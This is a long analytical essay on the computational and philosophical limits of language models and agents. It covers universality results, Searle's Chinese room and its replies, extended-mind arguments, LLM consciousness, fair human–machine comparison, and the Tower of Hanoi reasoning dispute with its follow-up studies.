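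Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape the limit. First, each pass still performs the same amount of computation, while a single step of the task may need more. But a model can often divide such a step into smaller ones, and a trace of polynomial length is in principle enough for every problem in P. Second, they argue that the number of tokens available for reasoning is far too small for many complex tasks. That is a real constraint, but it depends on the number of tokens allowed, not on N²·d.

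They also concede that several LLMs working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that covers agents. Vishal Sikka later told Wired that the paper was about a "pure LLM" and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations" (quoted in Landymore, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*). Sikka thereby gives up the theorem's claim about agents, at least for agents with such components.

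### How little universality requires

A skeptic can accept that agents are Turing-complete and still be unimpressed. The rules of Schuurmans's universal machine fit in a 30-entry table. With an unlimited tape, that table can run any program, but few people would call it intelligent. Schuurmans's prompts also contained the possible results, so the model only had to pick the right one. Cui and colleagues note that if the harness can run Python, the system is Turing-complete regardless of which model it contains.

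In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) showed that the model doesn't even need training. They used a different universal system, with 1,857 rules. A Llama 4 model applied all the rules correctly when its prompt listed them. They then took networks with random weights and trained only a codebook, which translates between the rules' symbols and the networks' inputs and outputs. Every run succeeded once the networks were large enough. They conclude that training improves "programmability", meaning how easily the ability to compute can be used through ordinary language, but doesn't create that ability.

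They attribute this universality to the model's own decoding. Their procedure reads from the front of a growing text and appends to the end, which Cui and colleagues would count as context management. The same experiment can therefore be evidence about the model or the harness, depending on whether one counts this procedure as part of the model.

Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that reported failures at planning and reasoning are failures of prompting, not inherent computational limits. Their result shows that, with unlimited memory, a suitable prompt exists for every computable task. But finding that prompt may require someone who already knows how to solve the task and can spell out each step. If a model produces a bad plan when someone asks for one in plain words, the plan is still bad even if a better prompt exists.

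Like the theorems about traces, universality results assume that every step is correct. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 10,000. Schuurmans could rule out errors by testing all 29 prompts, but nobody can list every situation that an agent might face when it repairs software or books a trip.

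The theorems refute the claim that a frozen network can perform only a restricted class of computations, no matter what memory and control loop surround it.

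## The Chinese room and the systems reply

Someone can accept that a language model with memory can run any program and still deny that it understands anything. Decades before LLMs existed, the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) imagined a program that answers every question as well as a person would, and argued that a computer running it would understand nothing. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether to look for understanding in one part of a machine or in the whole.

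### Searle's thought experiment

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it held general information about restaurants. Searle objected to what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

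Searle imagines taking the computer's place. He knows no Chinese, and someone locks him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then gets a second batch and rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes alone. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions. They call the rules the program, and the symbols he returns the answers.

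After a while the rules are so good, and Searle so practiced, that his answers look just like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to a reader outside the room, the two sets of answers are "equally good". But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either. He says its understanding is zero, not partial like his own understanding of German.

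### Memorizing the rules

According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes a ledger of rules, scratch paper and stores of Chinese symbols.

Searle answers by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols and does all the work in his head, so he could even work outdoors. Everything in the system is now inside him, but he still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

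A defender of the reply could say that the man now has two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that each understands its own language. Searle answers that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle comes after which. The only reason to think the Chinese subsystem knows more is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute was about whether right answers are enough. Searle adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, so anyone who accepts the systems reply will have trouble denying that stomachs understand.

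Katherine Hayles accepts a conclusion of this sort in *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (National Humanities Center, 2009). She argues that the room "knows" Chinese, at least in a behavioral sense, if we treat everything in it as one extended cognitive system. On this view the rule book and the slot in the door are each a "cognizer". Hayles says that words such as "know" and "understand" change their meaning here and no longer imply awareness. But Searle was asking about the kind of understanding he has of English, so her argument mostly addresses a different question.

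Searle treated the "robot reply" in much the same way. In that reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle answered that some of the Chinese symbols would then come from the camera and others would move the legs, but the man wouldn't know that and would just have more symbols to sort. An LLM whose harness sends it web pages and the output of programs also gets more symbols, so Searle would presumably have rejected Shanahan's view that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats with each such addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and things, but it doesn't follow that every link is wrong.

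### Copeland on the missing premise

Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, objects to the logic of Searle's argument, which starts from a fact about the man and ends with a conclusion about the system. Copeland parodies it with the argument that a company can't have sold any pyjamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans its offices, never has. That inference is invalid whether or not the company has sold any, and Copeland likewise leaves aside whether the system understands. He agrees with Searle that the systems reply assumes what it should prove and that Schank's program understood nothing.

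Memorizing the rules makes the inference valid only with the added premise that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland calls this the Part-Of principle and imagines a counterexample. Researchers kidnap a man, imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without harming his other faculties, and wire that area to a keyboard and a screen. The program proves theorems in a branch of logic. The man watches the proofs appear but can't understand them, so part of him can do something he can't.

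Searle could insist that the man can now prove theorems, even if he says he can't. But then the man in the Chinese room might also understand Chinese without knowing it, and Searle's argument depends on taking his word that he doesn't. Alternatively, Searle could limit the principle to understanding. He would probably say that the patch of cortex doesn't understand logic any more than the rule book understands Chinese. This seems to me the better option, but it needs an argument, and Copeland points out that Searle never gave one for any version of the principle.

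Schank's program consisted of hand-written rules, while an LLM is a neural network. Searle later extended his argument to networks by imagining a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one artificial neuron. He concludes that the gym doesn't understand Chinese, because nobody in it does. Copeland thinks the unsupported inference from part to whole is even more obvious here. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland similarly argued that a whole brain can understand English even though no single neuron does.

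Copeland also objects that the people in the gym only simulate the network. Searle himself often said that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. If a simulation can lack what the real thing has, then the gym's lack of understanding is little evidence that the network lacks it too.

### Other minds in the room

The virtual mind reply holds that the running program creates a new mind, and that this mind, rather than the man or the whole system, understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to responses by Marvin Minsky and others in 1980, and credits the philosopher David Cole with developing it most fully. If the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle, whose memories and opinions have no influence on them. A program might also answer Chinese questions as one character and Korean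 questions as another, each denying any knowledge of the other's language. A single mind could hardly be both characters, so Cole concludes that any minds here are distinct from the machinery that produces them.

This adds the character a chatbot plays to the model and the system as a candidate for what understands. But Cole concludes only that if something understands Chinese, it isn't the man. That is a good reason not to settle the question by whether the man understands, but it doesn't show that anyone else does. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the work of people following a procedure without their being aware of it.

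Ned Block had raised a similar doubt two years before Searle's paper. He imagined the population of China phoning one another in the pattern in which neurons fire when someone is in pain, and asked whether the nation could be in pain although none of its citizens was. But Block was also among the first to press the systems reply against Searle. He thought that if a man memorized the program, the result would be more like multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head, and the man wouldn't become the system. Block also thought that Searle's argument relied on an intuition that certain things don't think, and that we should sometimes overrule such intuitions.

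Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump" and suspected that its slowness contributes to the intuition that it doesn't understand. A man using a rule book could take a very long time to produce one reply, and Dennett held that a creature too slow to cope with its surroundings isn't intelligent in any practical sense. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. I think Maudlin is right about understanding, though speed matters for an agent that must act by a deadline.

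Dennett also objected that a program can't even add two numbers until something runs it, and that a running program is a physical process with effects. He was responding to Searle's argument that a program has only syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) and that syntax can't produce meaning. The objection applies directly to LLMs, because a file of weights answers no questions until a computer uses it. Searle holds that running a program adds only the power to produce the next arrangement of symbols, and that anything else a particular machine does is irrelevant to the program.

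### Where the language model sits

The man in the room corresponds to a computer's processor, since he carries out the elementary steps. The rule book corresponds to the network's weights and the code that runs them, and the scratch paper to the context and the numbers computed along the way. A running bare model is therefore the whole room, not just the man in it, and an agent, which adds a harness, is that room inside a larger one. If the systems reply works, it implies that the bare model understands. It gives no particular reason to think that the harness does too, although Copeland's warning about parts and wholes applies to both the bare model and the agent.

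Schuurmans's experiment gave an LLM the man's role: the model looked up the rule for each state and symbol while the harness kept the tape. If the tape contained a chess program, the model and harness together would play chess, and the model wouldn't need to know the game. Alan Turing had a similar idea in 1948. His "paper machine" was a set of written instructions that would let a person choose chess moves without knowing how to play, or even realizing that it was a game.

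Chess also shows that Searle's argument is about understanding rather than performance. If the operator of the paper machine memorizes the instructions, he can play without the papers. The statement "this man can't play chess without the manual" was true before and is now false, whether or not he knows what a bishop is. Searle holds that memorizing the Chinese rules doesn't give the man any understanding of Chinese, but it does let him answer in Chinese on his own, which previously took the whole room.

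Searle had no reason to deny this, since he assumed that the answers were right. His argument therefore can't support a claim about results, such as that language models fail to plan, remember or act. If a system's plans work, it can plan in that sense, whatever it understands. A claim that models can't "really" reason is more ambiguous, because it may be about the answers or the understanding behind them. If someone would still make the claim even if every answer were correct, they are making Searle's kind of argument, which test scores can't settle.

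Searle and defenders of the systems reply disagree about whether the room understands Chinese, but neither side infers from the room's good performance that the man understands it.

### Hutchins and the ship's chart

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins found people making that kind of inference about human beings. *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* details his main case, navigation on a US Navy ship in the days of paper charts. A navigator measures the direction from the ship to a landmark and sets that angle on a plotting tool with a protractor. The navigator then lays the tool on the chart so that its arm passes through the landmark, and draws a pencil line. The ship must be somewhere on this line. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. A third line is used as a check. The three lines usually form a triangle, and a smaller triangle means the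 measurements agree better.

The navigators don't have to do trigonometry in their heads, because the chart and the tool turn the calculation into lining things up and drawing. Someone who saw only the angles going in and the position coming out might well think a navigator had done the trigonometry mentally.

Hutchins thinks his own field made this mistake. In the last chapter of his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*, he argued that cognitive science had committed a "fundamental category error" by taking the properties of a person working with tools and other people for properties of whatever is inside the person. In his guide to the chapter, UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, he says this error led the field to put symbols in the head as the basic architecture of thought. People do manipulate symbols, but often with pencil and paper and a colleague looking on. Hutchins prefers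 to regard such activity as thinking itself rather than as a sign of hidden thinking elsewhere. The extended mind thesis goes further and counts some of the tools as parts of the mind.

Hutchins's argument warns against the same step with AI agents, but it helps less in deciding how much each part of a system contributes. He concedes that the book gave a "profoundly incomplete answer" to the question of how cognitive properties arise from interaction, and that it said almost nothing about the navigators as flesh-and-blood people. The navigators matter because lines that cross at a shallow angle give a poor position. Before each round of measurements, a navigator, rather than the chart, has to work out where the ship will be and choose landmarks that suit that spot.

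### Extended models and language agents

Philosophers have since asked whether LLMs could have experiences, as Block asked about the population of China. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) answers differently for pure language models and for what he calls LLM+ systems, which add, for example, images, a physical or virtual body, database queries and the ability to run code.

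Asking the system is of little use. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, partly because it said so when he suggested that it would like people to know it was. Reed Berkowitz then put Lemoine's question to another model, GPT-3, with "not" inserted before "sentient". In some runs GPT-3 agreed that it wasn't sentient, and in another it said that it was.

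Chalmers then considers six things that consciousness might require and that the LLMs of the time arguably lacked:

- a biological basis
- senses and a body
- models of the world and of itself
- recurrent processing, in which later stages feed back into earlier ones
- a global workspace, a central clearing-house that collects information from many unconscious modules and makes it available to all of them
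- unified agency, meaning stable goals and beliefs of its own instead of a shifting set of characters

For illustration, Chalmers gives each of the six proposed requirements at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary for consciousness. If the six were independent, a system that lacked them all would have at most a (2/3)^6 chance of being conscious, or about 9%. The figure should be higher because they aren't independent, though requirements nobody has thought of may lower it. He estimates the chance at under 10% for the LLMs of the day.

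He considers all the obstacles except biology temporary. He thinks it reasonable to give a better than even chance that sophisticated LLM+ systems with the other properties will exist within a decade, and at least an even chance that such systems would be conscious. Together these give a chance of 25% or more that there will be conscious LLM+ systems within a decade. He warns against taking any of the numbers too seriously, but the two estimates differ largely because he is judging different things.

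However, an LLM+ isn't the same as a scaffolded system. A harness can supply external memory, a camera feed or a robot to control. Some of Chalmers's other remedies would change the network itself, for example by making its architecture recurrent, or by training it from scratch on data from a single individual to get a more unified agent. If an LLM+ turned out to be conscious, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the harness or a different network had made the difference.

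A running model may have recurrence even if a single pass does not. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) finds no genuine recurrence within one pass, but Chalmers counts the sampling loop as a limited form of it. Nobody has shown that feedback through written tokens is the kind that theories of consciousness describe.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply one such theory, global workspace theory, to language agents, which are systems that decide what to do using an LLM, stored memories and plans. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), they argue that if the theory is right, such agents could easily be made conscious, if they aren't already. The theory is about how the parts of a system share information, so finding out whether an agent is conscious would require studying the design of the whole agent rather than the LLM alone. The theory also doesn't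 require a conscious system to contain an LLM. As *AI and Consciousness* recounts, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading advocate, argued with two collaborators in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward tweaks.

This would not have persuaded Searle, since a workspace made of software is still a program. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines, and he left open whether something with a different chemistry could do what brains do. Someone can also accept the systems reply without believing that software can be conscious. Block, who used that reply against Searle, holds that consciousness may well need a kind of electrochemical processing that silicon chips lack.

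## Human aids, fair comparison and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

The navigators Hutchins studied needed charts and plotting tools, and most people need at least pencil and paper for a long calculation. So when a model fails without aids, how much that counts against it depends partly on how well people would do without theirs.

### Turing's person with paper

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) arrived at the Turing machine by analyzing what a "computer" does, which then meant a person who calculates. This person writes symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. What the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and on the person's "state of mind". The person can take in only a few squares at a time, since nobody can tell at a glance whether two long rows of nines have the same length. The number of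 states of mind is also finite, but Turing didn't consider this a serious restriction, because a person can write more symbols instead of using more complicated states of mind.

Replacing the person's states of mind with a table of rules and the paper with a tape gives a Turing machine. The usual standard for what is computable is therefore modeled on a person with paper. Without paper, this person would be as limited as an agent whose harness only summarizes, but few people would conclude from this that humans can't calculate.

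In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky, partly in work with the psychologist George Miller, distinguished competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they manage to do on a given occasion). English grammar allows the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but most listeners get lost in it. Chomsky and Miller attributed this to limited memory rather than ignorance of grammar. Given time and a pencil, listeners can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died, but only if they know English.

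One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to supply an aid that doesn't do the work itself and see whether the ability appears. Someone who needs paper to multiply eight-digit numbers still knows how to multiply, but someone who needs a calculator may not know how.

### Otto's notebook

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for the extended mind thesis with an example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes everything he learns, and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook serves the same purpose as her memory. He always carries it, can consult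 it easily and trusts what he has written in it.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that being coupled to a mind doesn't make something part of it. They joked that otherwise a pencil would think that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They added that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as better recall for the last items on a list. Clark replied that coupling matters because it lets the notebook play the role of a memory, and that he had never argued from coupling alone.

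A harness that saves notes and puts them back into the context gives a model something like Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers's argument would support counting those notes as part of whatever remembers, while Adams and Aizawa's would support counting only the network. A tester doesn't have to settle this, because Otto can find the museum with his notebook and can't without it, whichever side is right. A doctor assessing his disease would have good reason to take the notebook away, but someone deciding whether he can travel alone would not.

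### Identical conditions or suitable ones

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied Chomsky's distinction to networks that recognize images. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted comparisons to be "species-fair", as psychologists try to make them when they test infants or animals. He proposed three ways of doing this, each based on an experiment that changed how researchers understood a machine's strange behavior:

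- **Limit machines like humans.** Changes too small for people to see can make a network label a cat as a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them also made people see a dog when the picture appeared briefly.
- **Limit humans like machines.** Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people had to do the same, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
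- **Fit the task to each test-taker.** People can recognize an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy drops abruptly once the patch gets too small. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen for networks, their accuracy dropped abruptly as well.

Firestone finds that none of these three adjustments explains why some networks performed near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. He compares this to the case of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught sign language because chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech. Nim learned some words but not the grammar, which made it more likely that the difference between chimpanzees and humans was real.

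ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles and games, follows the opposite principle. According to its *Official Testing Policy*, it tries to replicate "the exact same testing procedure for all test-takers", human or AI, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. Models get no code interpreter unless the published settings for a test include one.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. Because these participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treated the model's results as the combined performance of the model and its tools when it played in a harness that let it write and run its own programs.

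The same rule can affect a person and a model very differently. A person remembers the previous turn without writing it down, but a network keeps nothing between calls. The standard ARC Prize harness lets a model carry notes forward through a game, although ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad. A strict reading of "the exact same testing procedure" would forbid this. But a model with no record of earlier turns would be playing like a person with amnesia, so the exception makes the comparison fairer. Firestone recommends this kind of adjustment.

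### The Apple study

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many critics of language models took as proof that the models can't reason. The researchers tested models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a set of disks stacked on the first in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

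Moving a stack of n disks means moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moving the largest, and then moving the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. In general, n disks need 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which write long reasoning traces, and versions of both without such traces. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and let Claude and the DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest. The models could write out their working within the token limit, but they had no code interpreter, no physical puzzle and no warning when a move was illegal, so the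 unit tested was a bare model with a reasoning trace.

Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect at five disks, but got just under 80% right at seven and almost none at eight. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. The models wrote longer traces as the puzzles got harder, until they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left.

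Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. The collapse still came at about the same number of disks. They found this surprising because following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one. Providing the algorithm also made no difference on a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces must swap sides. This result is less striking because the algorithm for that puzzle was a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, which is still a lot of work to carry out by hand.

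### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the models ran out of space or deliberately cut their answers short, rather than failing to reason. It quotes one model's explanation: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

An early version of the comment assumed that models had to rewrite the whole list after every move, which would have used up the limit at around seven disks. Lawsen later corrected this. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen then suggested that models misjudge how much room they have. This may account for some unfinished lists, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move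 at eight disks typically came after about 40 or 50 moves, and making an illegal move doesn't save space. In a separate retest, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens, and none of their answers was cut off.

A second objection, that the Apple study marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles, was clearly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The revised version of the study drops these cases and responds that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

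Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only solvable crossings, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time from the current position, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Adding parts to a system can evidently make it less capable, since two copies of the model that took turns ran into trouble at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth.

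Other reruns gave models tools. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which would take 32,767 moves to write out. They were right nearly every time and used under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. Sheraz Khan, Subha Madhavan and Kannan Natarajan called the collapse an "agentic gap" and reported that a model that had declared a puzzle impossible when answering in text solved it once it could use tools. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* reports that models collapsed no later than before when they could make one move at a time through an interface that showed them the new position, much as a person sees the pegs.

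The program helps because the computer that runs it keeps track of all 15 disks. Lawsen's test therefore shows that the models know the procedure, but not that they can carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools for this reason. They compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it for them. They also cite the Chinese room to illustrate that one can use tools effectively without understanding the problem. The exam is the better comparison, because for Searle even a flawless list of moves wouldn't show understanding.

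### Marcus on human failure

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus welcomed the Apple study as confirming his argument since 1998 that neural networks break down outside the range of their training data. He also raised an objection to it, that many people make mistakes with eight disks too. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, had told him that the study didn't claim that humans have no limits. Mirzadeh thought the telling result was that models did no better when they were given the algorithm.

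Marcus answers that people invented computers because humans are unreliable at long, tedious tasks, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. This is a sensible goal, but a test that gives the model no tools can't show whether a system meets it. A model that writes a correct program and has a computer run it is one such combination. Marcus concedes that models can sometimes do this but says they don't do it reliably either. The Apple study didn't test this ability.

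Marcus also argues that people often fail for lack of memory, and that LLMs, "with gigabytes of memory, shouldn't have the same excuse". But the model has to find each disk's latest position in a long record of earlier moves, and the amount of storage isn't the issue, since a few sheets of paper would give a person enough. Still, Marcus is right that these models weren't working from memory alone. The fair human comparison would be a person writing down 255 moves without a mistake, with plenty of paper but no puzzle to look at. Neither Marcus nor the Apple study reports how people do under those conditions.

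A reader commented on Marcus's post that an OpenAI product had solved the puzzle with nine disks "fine" and "even made an animation of it". The reader had used a finished product, which may well have run code, so the result doesn't contradict Apple's.

### Small errors that add up

A model's success rate can collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer even if the model is equally reliable at every move, so a collapse doesn't necessarily mean that it has stopped reasoning at some level of difficulty. If it makes each move correctly with the same probability p, it completes s moves without error with probability p^s. One more disk roughly doubles s, which roughly squares the chance of success. R1's 18.2% success rate with eight disks corresponds to one error in about 150 moves. At that rate it would solve 43% of puzzles with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

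*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for only the first part of a ten-disk solution and varying how many moves they had to give. It also shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorized answers. Accuracy fell along the curve that accumulating small random errors would produce. This also explains why giving models the algorithm didn't help. If they already knew the method, their mistakes came from carrying it out.

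But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. At a constant rate, Claude's success rate of nearly 80% at seven disks would fall to about 60% at eight, but it got almost none right. It also sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, and the shrinking traces suggest that models behave differently when a puzzle is too hard for them. Shojaee and colleagues rejected the related explanation that models fail because they pick tokens partly at random. When the researchers turned randomness off for R1, it collapsed at eight disks, slightly fewer than before. But this rules out only errors caused by random choice, and a model can also misread a position in the same way every time.

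It isn't clear that newer models avoid the problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar sharp collapse in tests that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, though these too are no longer the latest models.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a long reasoning trace before it answers, in a system called MAKER. At ten tokens per move, the list of moves would take over ten million tokens, about ten times what a large context window holds, so no model with such a window could write it out in one go on its own.

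A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have about a 1 in 10^456 chance of getting them all right. To have an even chance, it would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves.

MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
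- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

With two disks, the smaller disk moves to the middle peg, the larger one moves to the third peg, and the smaller one then moves on top of it. The same two rules work for any even number of disks, without planning ahead. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the harness puts into the next prompt.

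To catch errors, the harness asks for several answers to the same prompt and keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree. For every sequence of votes in which the wrong answer ends up ahead by k, there is a mirror image in which the right answer does. The two differ only by k votes, so the first is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

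| Chance that one answer is right | No vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Practically zero | Practically zero | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | Practically zero | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and every move was correct. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move. But the vote has to happen after every move, because if each call produced a long series of moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

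The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If a model always makes the same mistake in some position, voting won't correct it. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times, but the full run had some difficult positions, one of which took 18 votes. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and some of the wrong answers treated the bottom disk of a peg as the top one. The harness also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

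People chose the strategy, divided the task into single moves, decided what each prompt would contain, and designed the voting and the rules for discarding answers. One of these rules checked that every position listed each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once, which made the harness task-specific. The model had to apply the strategy to each position and write down the new position. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing "execution" and not "insight", though they note that models given no strategy most often suggest this one. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, they let the model split the problem into parts. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers.

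Apple found that performance collapses when a model must write a long solution on its own. MAKER doesn't refute that finding, but it shows that the errors behind such a collapse don't have to defeat every system that leaves the moves to a language model.

### When withholding an aid is fair

Testers can fairly withhold an aid to find out what a model does without it, particularly if the aid would do what they are testing. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can do long division may take away their calculators. By this standard, Apple's ban on code was fair. The results support the conclusion that the models tested couldn't reliably carry out a known procedure for hundreds of moves, even with plenty of room for working. The study went too far in suggesting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", since a one-off slip at the 45th move could produce the same final score as such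 a barrier.

Withholding an aid from a model is a double standard if the people it is compared with keep theirs. So is treating the same mistake as a slip in a person and as proof of missing ability in a machine. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related bias "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* explains as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Anyone who says a model can't reason because it fails the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks should be able to say how many people would succeed under the same conditions. Even careful human baselines can overstate how well people do. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median among players who completed that level, which leaves out everyone who didn't complete it.

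The bias can also favor the machine. If a model with a code interpreter beats people who weren't allowed a pencil, that doesn't show the model is better at the task. When the question is whether AI can do a job, both sides should have the tools they would normally use at work. An accountant may use a spreadsheet, so it makes little sense to reject an AI bookkeeper because the model inside it can't add long columns unaided, though the AI bookkeeper should still fail if the finished accounts are wrong.

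## Planning tests with and without outside help

A short recipe solves the Tower of Hanoi at any size, so the puzzle mostly tests whether a model can carry out a procedure. Planning benchmarks require the model to work out for itself which actions to take. Researchers have tested language models on them since 2022, both with and without a program that checks the plans.

### Three blocks and a hand

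A planning task consists of a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are true afterwards. Researchers usually write these tasks in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal and meets each action's preconditions along the way.

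Suppose blocks A and B stand on a table and C sits on top of A. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block that has nothing on it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

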